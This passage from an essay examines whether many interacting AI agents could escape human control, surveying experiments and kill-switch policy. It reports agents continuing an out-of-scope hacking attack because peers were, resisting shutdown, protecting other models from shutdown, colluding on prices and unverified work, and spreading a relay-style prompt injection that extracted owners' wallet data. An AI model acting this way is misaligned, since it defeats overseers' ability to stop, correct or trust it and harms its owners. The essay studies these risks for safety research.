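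Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. The Claude results give some support to Christiano, since better alignment of the individual model removed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The unchanged gap in the news task also shows that testing the members separately is not enough.

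The experiment provides less evidence about intent alignment. The organisations broke the developer's principles but gave their clients more of the profit the clients had asked for. Each organisation also worked for one client, so the results do not show how systems with rival owners would behave. Großmann concedes that none of the studies on this point established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

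A real incident suggests another way a group can affect its members. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Agents recognised that people had not intended the attack, but continued with it. One noted that the attack was out of scope and gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as a reason to continue. A single remark cannot show how common this reasoning is, but if agents treat one another's conduct as permission, a fault in a few members could spread to the rest.

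### The case for many limited systems

If aligning each system is not enough, rivalry between systems might provide the remaining protection. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from a non-profit organisation that studies future technologies, compares a society of AI systems to the United States Constitution. The framers gave each official limited power and set institutions against one another rather than relying on finding virtuous rulers. They accepted slower government in return for protection against tyranny. Similarly, many AI systems with different goals might restrain one another, and each would have an interest in preserving rules that let it trade with the rest. The chapter quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1988 that "AI systems can control AI systems".

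Foresight Institute also argues that an AI capable of taking over the world is dangerous even before anyone has built it. If a state believes, even wrongly, that a rival will soon have such an AI, it has a reason to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. States have less reason to strike in a world with many systems of similar strength.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, makes a more technical version of the case. It proposes building AI from many agents, each deliberately limited in what it can know, do or spend. For instance, if a single agent in an office assistant could read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone, a malicious web page could instruct it to send the data out. Three agents could instead do these jobs separately, with a fourth approving what leaves the company. Engineers can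 test a narrow agent against a short list of what it may do, and if something goes wrong, they can trace the failure to one agent and replace it. People can also read the messages between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a large model.

Hyland and colleagues claim only that this shifts the risks to areas where humanity has more experience, such as designing markets and institutions. They acknowledge that a group may behave in ways that are hard to predict from its members, and that the agent that assigns the work could become as powerful as the single system they want to avoid. They also note that several limited abilities may be unsafe in combination. For example, an agent that can design a factory but cannot spend money can get one built by working with an agent that can spend money but cannot design anything. Limiting each agent therefore makes it easier to control,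 but restricts the group only if somebody also limits how the agents combine.

Hyland and colleagues also count redundancy as a benefit, because the system keeps working when one agent fails. But redundancy also makes a system harder to stop on purpose, so designers would need to give people a way to stop all the agents that do a dangerous job, as well as a way to replace a faulty one.

### War, coalition and the sharing of control

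In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger's fifteenth recommended research direction is to classify the relations between AI systems and find ways to detect them, because both hostility and friendship could be dangerous. A war between AI systems could leave the Earth uninhabitable, and an unexpected coalition could take power from humanity. A balance of power has to avoid both outcomes, so the systems must be hostile enough to expose one another's misconduct but not so hostile that they fight.

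It can be hard to tell whether two parties are rivals. In an example from Critch and Krueger, Alice insists on reading a newsletter before Bob sends it out, and Bob thinks this is unnecessary. Alice may distrust Bob's judgement or his loyalty, or she may trust him completely and only want others to know that she approved the newsletter. An outsider who saw the reviews could not tell which of these was true. Someone watching two AI systems inspect each other would have the same problem, and the systems might also hide what they say, as AI agents have done in some experiments.

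Even real rivals may have no reason to protect a third party. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals wary of one another's growth, and they dealt with this partly by dividing Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Poland did not exist as a state again until 1918. The balance of power kept each of them from taking everything, but it did not protect Poland. In version 1d of the Production Web, three automated businesses do the same to the whole planet.

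A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose that ten AI systems each control 8% of the world's factories and weapons, that people control the remaining 20%, and that whichever side has more than half will win a conflict. A system that attacks alone will lose, with 8% against 92%. But if all ten attack people together, they have 80% against 20%, and each can gain another 2% of the total. They remain rivals, and none has grown relative to the others.

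People could try to break up the coalition by offering four of the ten systems slightly more than the 2% each would gain from the attack. People would still keep almost 12% for themselves, and together with the four systems they would control 52%. This would not always work, because the other six might raise their own offer. People would also have to discover the plan in time, convince the systems that they will keep their promise, and still have something to offer, which they would not if they had already handed over all the factories and weapons.

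Christiano's story suggests that machines might not need to make an agreement. When asked why the machines in it did not fight one another, he replied that they do all the time, for example when the marketing systems of two burger chains compete for customers. But if many of them prefer an outcome in which people are deceived, he said, they will tend to bring it about. He had no strong view on whether this would involve explicit coordination.

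Another reader asked why no inspection system would expose the plan and collect a large reward. Christiano answered that people in the story cannot understand the plan even when someone points out its dangers, and have heard so many false warnings that they cannot recognise a true one. A rival's report is useful only if people can check it or can find another system they have good reason to trust.

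That second system needs to be different from the first. Suppose ten inspectors each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 2% chance that all ten share a flaw that hides the plan from them, the chance that they all miss it is at least 2%. Ten companies that buy their inspectors from the same developer may be much closer to the second case, even if the companies are rivals.

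Rivalry can also weaken the first safeguard. In Critch's scenario, competition leads company boards to stop checking their automated chief executives, so adding more competitors might make each system less faithful. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring every company to keep its checks, since no company would then fall behind for keeping them. But the companies would have to obey the same rules while competing in everything else.

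Critch and Krueger leave open whether a balance of power would work. They write that people might use very powerful AI systems to keep one another in check if researchers can understand and manage the relations between those systems. If the relations prove too complicated, they write, researchers should advise governments to allow at most one very powerful system, or none. Allowing one would bring back the danger of a first strike that Foresight Institute describes, unless all the states that might strike shared control of it. Allowing none would require the kind of agreement between rivals that the 100 firms could not reach without help.

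## What do experiments with groups of present-day AI agents show?

Whether rival AI systems could keep one another in check depends partly on how they behave towards each other, which researchers can now observe directly. Their experiments provide evidence on some of the ingredients of collective prepotence, such as whether instructions spread from agent to agent and whether a habit survives when people replace a member of the group. They do not test collective prepotence itself, because none of the groups could transform the Earth and nobody tested whether a group could withstand an operator determined to stop it.

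*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes three kinds of failure that can be used to sort the findings. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents that share a goal fail to achieve it together. *Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none, including overfishing as well as war. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as with sellers in a market. As agents become more capable, they will probably miscoordinate less, since agents that communicate well can agree on a plan, but conflict and collusion may get worse.

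### Miscoordination

AI agents that work well on their own can still fail as a group. In an experiment from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2. The models were weak by the standards of 2026 and had no chance to agree on a side first. Such failures would usually make a group less dangerous, because systems that cannot coordinate will struggle to restore one another or share work.

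*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six AI agents that could talk to each other. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, long-term memory and computers on which they could run programs freely. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. The study shows that certain failures can happen, but not how often they do. Also, people started most of what the agents did.

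One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. An open-ended job like this is one way machines might keep working after people have forgotten about them. However, the whole exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, not much more than the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project produced per message.

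The agents were also easy to stop. When an earlier conversation looked like an endless loop, the owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. On another occasion, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did nothing about it, and Flux took about six minutes to sort it out.

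Some of the cooperation was useful. A researcher asked Doug, one of the two Claude agents, to teach the other, Mira, to download research papers, which Doug had learned to do with human help. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported the problems, Doug suggested another address, and the download worked. Doug supplied an ability that Mira lacked, as in Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork AGI hypothesis, but a generally capable network of agents would have to do this across thousands of skills.

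Agreement between the agents could be very weak evidence that they were right. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the message. But they checked the claim by messaging that same chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim were true, and each took the other's agreement as further support. Agreement among ten inspectors with the same flaw would be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

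### Conflict and the spread of instructions

In the clearest case of hostility between agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to adopt a "constitution", which Ash stored as a link to a web page that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added holidays with special rules to the page. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash emailed another agent, Flux, a manipulative message meant to make it shut down. Ash also sent the link, unprompted, to a third agent, Jarvis, giving the researcher a way to influence Jarvis too.

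Microsoft Research tested this kind of spread on a larger network. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person and running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, exchange private messages and trade, and they had been doing so for weeks before the tests.

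The researchers disguised a theft as a relay game. They sent one agent a message with instructions to hand over its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group received the message and disclosed data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused more than 100 calls to the models, at the owners' expense.

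All the owners ended up worse off, so the result fits the broad definition of conflict, although the agents were gullible rather than hostile. The result is mainly evidence about how a message spreads among agents. Once the message was spreading, stopping the sender would not have helped, because the agents were passing it on themselves. But a simple limit that the operator had set in advance did stop it.

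The test also leaves open whether such a message could spread through a large network. Each agent forwarded it to only one other, so a single refusal would have ended the chain. If every agent had a 10% chance of refusing, the message would get past six agents about 53% of the time, but past fifty only about 0.5% of the time. A message that asked each agent to forward it to two others would spread more like an epidemic. With the same 10% chance of refusal, each agent that forwarded it would reach an average of 1.8 others willing to do the same. The message would keep spreading until it ran out of new agents, unless more than half of them refused. Microsoft Research doesn't report testing such a message.

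A few agents on the platform did become more cautious. One, instructed only to protect its owner's private data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Similarly, in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug warned another agent, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and Mira stopped complying with them.

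These warnings matter because a few wary agents can stop a message that passes along a single chain, but they can't contain one that branches unless they make many other agents wary too. A popular post might do that. Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much the manifesto reduced the success of attacks.

Agents that watch one another can also join in accusing an innocent one. In another test on the same platform, the researchers got a well-regarded agent to post a false claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. The agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of the comments. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. If people relied on rival AI systems to expose one another's misconduct, they would have to tell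 true accusations from false ones that many agents had endorsed.

Testing each agent separately might not reveal these weaknesses. In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions that fooled smaller models, yet even GPT-5 struggled in the network tests. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the two tests used different models and settings. A better experiment would test the same model against the same attack, first alone and then in a group.

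### What researchers measured on Moltbook

The best-known network of agents is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. The site became famous for screenshots of posts that seemed to show AI agents becoming conscious. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

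Posts on Moltbook are poor evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone. *The Moltbook Illusion* points out that any person with an API key, a code that lets software use the site, could post as an agent. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that an exposed database had revealed millions of these keys. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop.

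Who replied to whom is easier to measure, even if nobody knows who controlled each account. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that the average path between two agents was 3.44 steps long and the longest was nine, and concluded that information could spread rapidly. This conclusion calls for some caution because the agents had 4.164 connections on average and about 1.1% of all possible connections existed, which implies a sample of only about 380 agents.

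The study also divided these agents into 366 *strongly connected components*, sets in which every agent can reach every other by following links in the direction they point. Since there were only about 380 agents, nearly every one must have been in a component by itself. A message following these links could have travelled in a loop, as the one on Microsoft's platform did, among a few dozen agents at most. Messages might spread further than these links, because agents can read a post without replying to it.

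*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that highly connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones. If messages spread mainly through the highly connected agents, people might be able to slow the spread by removing a few accounts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises other research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of posts that got upvotes, so a voting system may make agents more alike without anybody directing them. It also mentions coordinated swarms that stole API keys, but these are weak evidence about AI agents unless researchers can rule out human direction.

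People could also intervene in Moltbook at a single point, because its owner could end all contact through the site by switching it off. However, the agents ran on other people's computers and could have continued elsewhere.

### Collusion

In markets, the danger is that agents will cooperate too well. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents running on the model DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products in a simulated market. In each period, the agents set their prices and then saw their own sales and profits. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and "myopic" ones over a short period. The researchers compared the final prices with the competitive level, the price at which no seller can gain by changing its price alone:

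| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |

These results count against the idea that large, varied groups of AI systems will coordinate easily. With five sellers, prices were almost competitive. Collusion between two sellers weakened when they had different goals or different information. It did not weaken when one model was larger than the other, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. However, the agents could signal to one another only through their prices. Agents that could exchange messages might coordinate in larger numbers.

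High prices do not prove that sellers are coordinating. In a real cartel, a seller that cuts its price can expect the others to punish it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's later prices came from the cut, apart from some noise in running the models. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period. Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment only if it was stronger than a seller seeking only current profit would make and the cut was unprofitable.

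Only one of the nine pricing agents that worked from a prompt alone punished its rival. Most of the cartel-like results came from fixed rules that ignored the state of the market. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different opponents, which produced one kind of agent that matched price cuts and another that did not react to them. Both kinds earned the same high profits when paired with copies of themselves.

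High prices are harder to end if the agents punish one another than if they merely share a habit. Punishment can push an agent that changes its behavior to change back, which makes it harder to change the group one member at a time. Agents that only share a habit do nothing to keep one another in it. Keppo and colleagues accept that their experiments do not show how the agents reached high prices, but reply that consumers suffer either way. That is a good reason for regulators to care about high prices, but prices alone cannot show that a group maintains itself.

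Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested more directly whether collusion survives the replacement of a member. Two agents checked each other's programming work. They were allowed to accept it only after reading the complete record of the other's tests, but they could exchange only 200 characters at a time, far too few for the record, so they could obey the rule only by rejecting everything. However, they earned points for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it, and many pairs began to accept work based on a summary. Once a pair had done so twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair from that point several times under different conditions. The experiment used three models, 15 saved histories per model, and 1,325 runs in total.

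In one condition, Cahyono replaced one of the two agents with a new one while the points continued. Pairs running on GPT-6-Luna colluded again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, pairs of new agents always colluded that quickly, so keeping an old member could not raise the rate. When the new agent ran on a different model from its partner, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

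This is small-scale evidence for what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, since the result was often the same when different agents filled the same role. But the process depended on the reward, and once the points stopped, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, even though their partners often did. When Cahyono kept both original agents and told them the points had stopped, they still colluded in 56% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model.

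The agents' memory was redundant, much like a group with spare members. Cahyono deleted either their past chats, their private notes or the reasons they had given for accepting or rejecting work. The collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. Wiping both agents' entire memories when the points stopped ended it every time. So did removing the original problem. When Cahyono let the agents send complete records and planted faulty work, the colluding agents wrongly accepted that work in only 2 of 135 cases.

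The experiment tested only pairs of agents that had already colluded, in a single game. Accepting a summary was a fairly sensible response to a rule that was impossible to follow. More importantly, one person controlled the rewards, the channel and both memories, whereas the owners of thousands of separate systems would have to agree before anyone could reset them all. Those systems might also learn the same behaviour again if the incentives stayed in place.

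### Protecting other models and resisting shutdown

None of the groups described so far worked to keep its own members running. But the 2026 study *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that leading AI models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown. Agents that did this outside a laboratory could make a group harder to stop, as machines that restart one another do.

Such findings fall well short of showing that AI agents would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the argument that since some present models resist shutdown, some future ones will resist it even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad grants some evidence of resistance today, and thinks few critics would deny that some future models will probably resist shutdown unless developers intervene. The inference from resistance in some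 situations to resistance in catastrophic ones is doubtful, because a model might have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that outweigh its own continuation when the stakes are high.

Thorstad examines a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But this was only one study of one task, with no significant harm at stake. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance nearly disappeared in two of the three and remained common only in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown, or why people wanted it. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from unclear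 instructions.

These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the shutdown experiments. They do not settle whether a group of AI systems can be prepotent, because replacement or dependence can make a group unstoppable even if every member obeys an order to shut down.

Even a low rate of resistance can matter in a large group, because the few systems that stay on might restart the rest. Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 2% of runs under the strongest instruction Schlatter and colleagues tried, which put shutdown above every other instruction. In that experiment, an operator could have closed the program from outside.

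## Could people stop very many AI systems at once today?

An operator can shut down one program from outside, but shutting down thousands of connected programs raises additional problems. Critch and Krueger describe two of them in ARCHES.

### When safe shutdowns are unsafe together

One problem is that stopping everything may itself do harm. A hospital can cope if one doctor is ill, but not if every doctor is ill on the same day. The other is that a few systems may miss the command and keep running without the systems they normally work with. Pilots take off safely every day, but doing so would be extremely dangerous if air traffic controllers around the world were on strike. Anyone who stops some systems therefore also has to stop the ones that rely on them to run safely.

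Suppose a company has one agent that orders 500 pallets of stock an hour and another that cancels 480 of them because the warehouse is nearly full. The company can safely stop both. If it stops only the second agent, the first will order 5,000 pallets in ten hours instead of the 200 the company wanted.

The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts a real accident of this kind in *The Law of Stop*. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. This was a sensible way to deal with the fire, but it caused the air brakes to lose pressure. The train rolled into the town, and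 the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Engineers at chemical plants avoid such accidents by planning the order of a shutdown. They can do this because they know which parts of the plant depend on which. Nobody has a comparable plan for AI agents that belong to different owners and find one another as they work.

Critch and Krueger also ask what it means to shut down a system that can send its code to another system first. Today's large models are slow to copy. If a model's files take up one terabyte, sending them over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, so people who act within seconds can stop the transfer. But an agent's plans and notes may fill only a few pages. If another agent already runs on the same model, it could receive those pages in less than a second and continue the job after the first agent is shut down.

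People could prevent such a handover by cutting the links between the systems before switching any of them off. But this would also separate the ordering agent from the agent that cancels its orders. A safe procedure has to deal with both dangers, and the right order of steps will differ from group to group.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

People have interrupted a large group of programs with rival owners at least once. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered. Much of the fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

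An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts and used a program to do it. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought what it sold for the first nine minutes. They then sold heavily for three minutes, which raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster. There were few other buyers, so the high-frequency traders traded contracts back and forth among themselves for another minute and a half.

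High volume usually means that many people want to trade, but here it was misleading. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900, or 9%, in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading within the minute, the program would sell more than one contract in response, so its sales could keep growing by themselves.

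At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. By then, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. Regulators found that selling pressure eased and buyers showed more interest during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, but not proof, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

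The pause applied to every program at the same moment, whoever owned it, because all trading in the E-Mini went through one exchange. The exchange had written the rule beforehand, and nobody had to find the program at fault or persuade its owner to stop. Five seconds without trading also did very little harm.

The exchange interrupted trading between the programs without switching any of them off. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. People may therefore be able to make a group harmless without stopping its members, if the harm comes from how the members interact and they all interact in one place.

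A second crisis began at about the same time in individual shares. These trade on many exchanges, so a pause at one futures exchange could not stop it directly. The following month, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule requiring every US exchange to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). One rule could cover every exchange because a single regulator had authority over them all.

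### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

For AI systems in general, Perez has collected the most detailed evidence of who stops them, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified 1,400 incidents, and where their classifications differed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance. He then excluded incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

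In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Perez did not count a system as stopped if it was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop.

Institutions stopped the AI system in most of the remaining 241 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

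Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. He found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal authority to use a technical means that existed, or the technical means did not exist. Which of these was missing depended greatly on how independently the system acted:

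| Kind of system | Authority was missing | Technical means were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that do not act by themselves | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Systems that act over many steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

The bottom row suggests that new laws would solve most of the problem, but the row for independent systems suggests that they would do little for AI agents. The latter row covers only 35 incidents, though, and few of them concern software agents. Of the 30 that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. In some cases, the missing technology was something other than an off switch. In one case from Perez's wider discussion, a Tesla drove under a white lorry because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. The car needed to recognise the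 danger in time, rather than obey a command to stop.

The total for missing authority is also uncertain. Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, though he acknowledges that companies cannot reliably screen out such content in advance. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. Because stops that prevent harm are less likely to make the news, the 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop harmful systems.

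Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, so this count is weak evidence about the large teams of agents that companies ran in 2026.

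Perez's best example of stopping machines with many different owners is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. The United States let aircraft already in the air land first, and later required repairs before any 737 MAX could fly again. Regulators could act this quickly because they knew where the aircraft were and airlines need their permission to fly. A grounded aircraft also cannot copy itself. Most AI agents need no such permission, and no regulator has a list of them.

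### Where people can cut off AI agents

Powerful AI systems run on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Perez points out that a language model only produces output, and a program has to turn that output into an action such as sending an email. People can therefore stop an agent by turning off its model, closing the program, blocking its passwords and digital keys, or shutting down the computers it runs on. Different companies often control these, so no single company can stop all the agents.

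A company that hosts a model can cut off very many users at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. During the withdrawal, any agent that could run only on Fable 5 would have stopped working, wherever its owner lived.

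Agents that can use several models are harder to stop in this way. A developer can write a program that switches to another company's model when the first is unavailable. If the companies that host models cut off these agents one after another, the agents may keep moving to whichever model is still available. The companies would have to act together, and even then they could not switch off downloaded copies of the models that some developers publish for anyone to use.

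The attack on Hugging Face that METR investigated came a month after the Anthropic order. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents and had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could shut the agents down, and it didn't trace the intrusion to them until four days later.

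OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Axios reports that when a monitoring AI raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Half an hour may still be a long time for a large group. A team would send about 15,000 messages in that time at the average rate of the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

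An operator can cut an agent off from other services without turning off its model, by blocking its credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to access them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator stop one request, one agent or a company's whole account. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. However, the block only works with services that check the credentials, and one company's operator cannot stop another company's agents.

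In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, made a more ambitious proposal for chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Many AI systems would then depend on licences that people could withhold. But chips without this mechanism would keep working, countries would have to cooperate to put it in all the most advanced chips, and designers would need to protect it against sophisticated attacks.

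### Sub-agents that keep running

Even a single owner can fail to stop every agent in a group. An agent with a large task may start sub-agents to do parts of the work. If the sub-agents run as separate programs with their own credentials, they may become what programmers call orphans, which are programs that keep running after the program that started them has stopped.

Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and so on until there are four levels below the first agent. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. An operator who closes only the first leaves 120 running, perhaps on several companies' computers. Perez notes a similar problem with tasks an agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. To stop the agent cleanly, an operator has to deal with each of these separately.

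One remedy is to give sub-agents short-lived credentials. If each agent has to renew its credentials every ten minutes with the agent above it, shutting down the first agent will leave the lowest level without valid credentials after at most 40 minutes. If one central service renews all the credentials, the operator can cut off every level within ten minutes. Sub-agents could still think and exchange messages, but they could not use services that require valid credentials.

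Railways also treated silence as a reason to stop. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver whose train set off a small explosive warning on the track had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. But under this principle, a communication fault also stops the traffic. If the service that renewed credentials broke down, it might halt thousands of useful agents at once, which brings back the problem of the hospital without doctors.

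### Who may order a shutdown?

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering an AI system through a hosted service or something similar. It would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

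The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. Under the bill, such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The penalty for violating these emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day, which is more than 14 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but about 15% of the daily revenue of a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

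The bill would help most when one large company's system is dangerous. It would help less with groups of systems, because the Secretary could give orders only to the company whose system was involved in an incident. In the flash crash, the firm's program did what its owner had told it to, and the harm came from its interaction with other firms' programs. In a similar crash among AI agents, there might be no single company for the Secretary to blame. The order would also come after an incident, whereas the Chicago exchange's rule took effect during the crash.

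Many AI systems would fall outside the bill, including small companies' systems and copies that people had downloaded for personal use. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could widen them, but would still have trouble finding every private copy. In its favour, the bill would require the Secretary to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure and whether companies should move essential work to a backup first.

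As of early October 2026, Congress had not passed this or any other law that set up a system for stopping AI, according to Perez. He examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems that are already running. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a means of interruption, but leaves its use to their operators. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, which could stop many systems that depend on it.

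Greater power to stop AI systems is risky because attackers could use it too. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez also cites an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A master switch for thousands of agents would need much better protection than that agent had.

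### Shutting down the internet

If AI systems spread beyond the reach of any company or government, people might consider measures that affect the whole world. Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that an AI that had spread across the world posed a catastrophic threat, and asked what the United States could do by itself at short notice.

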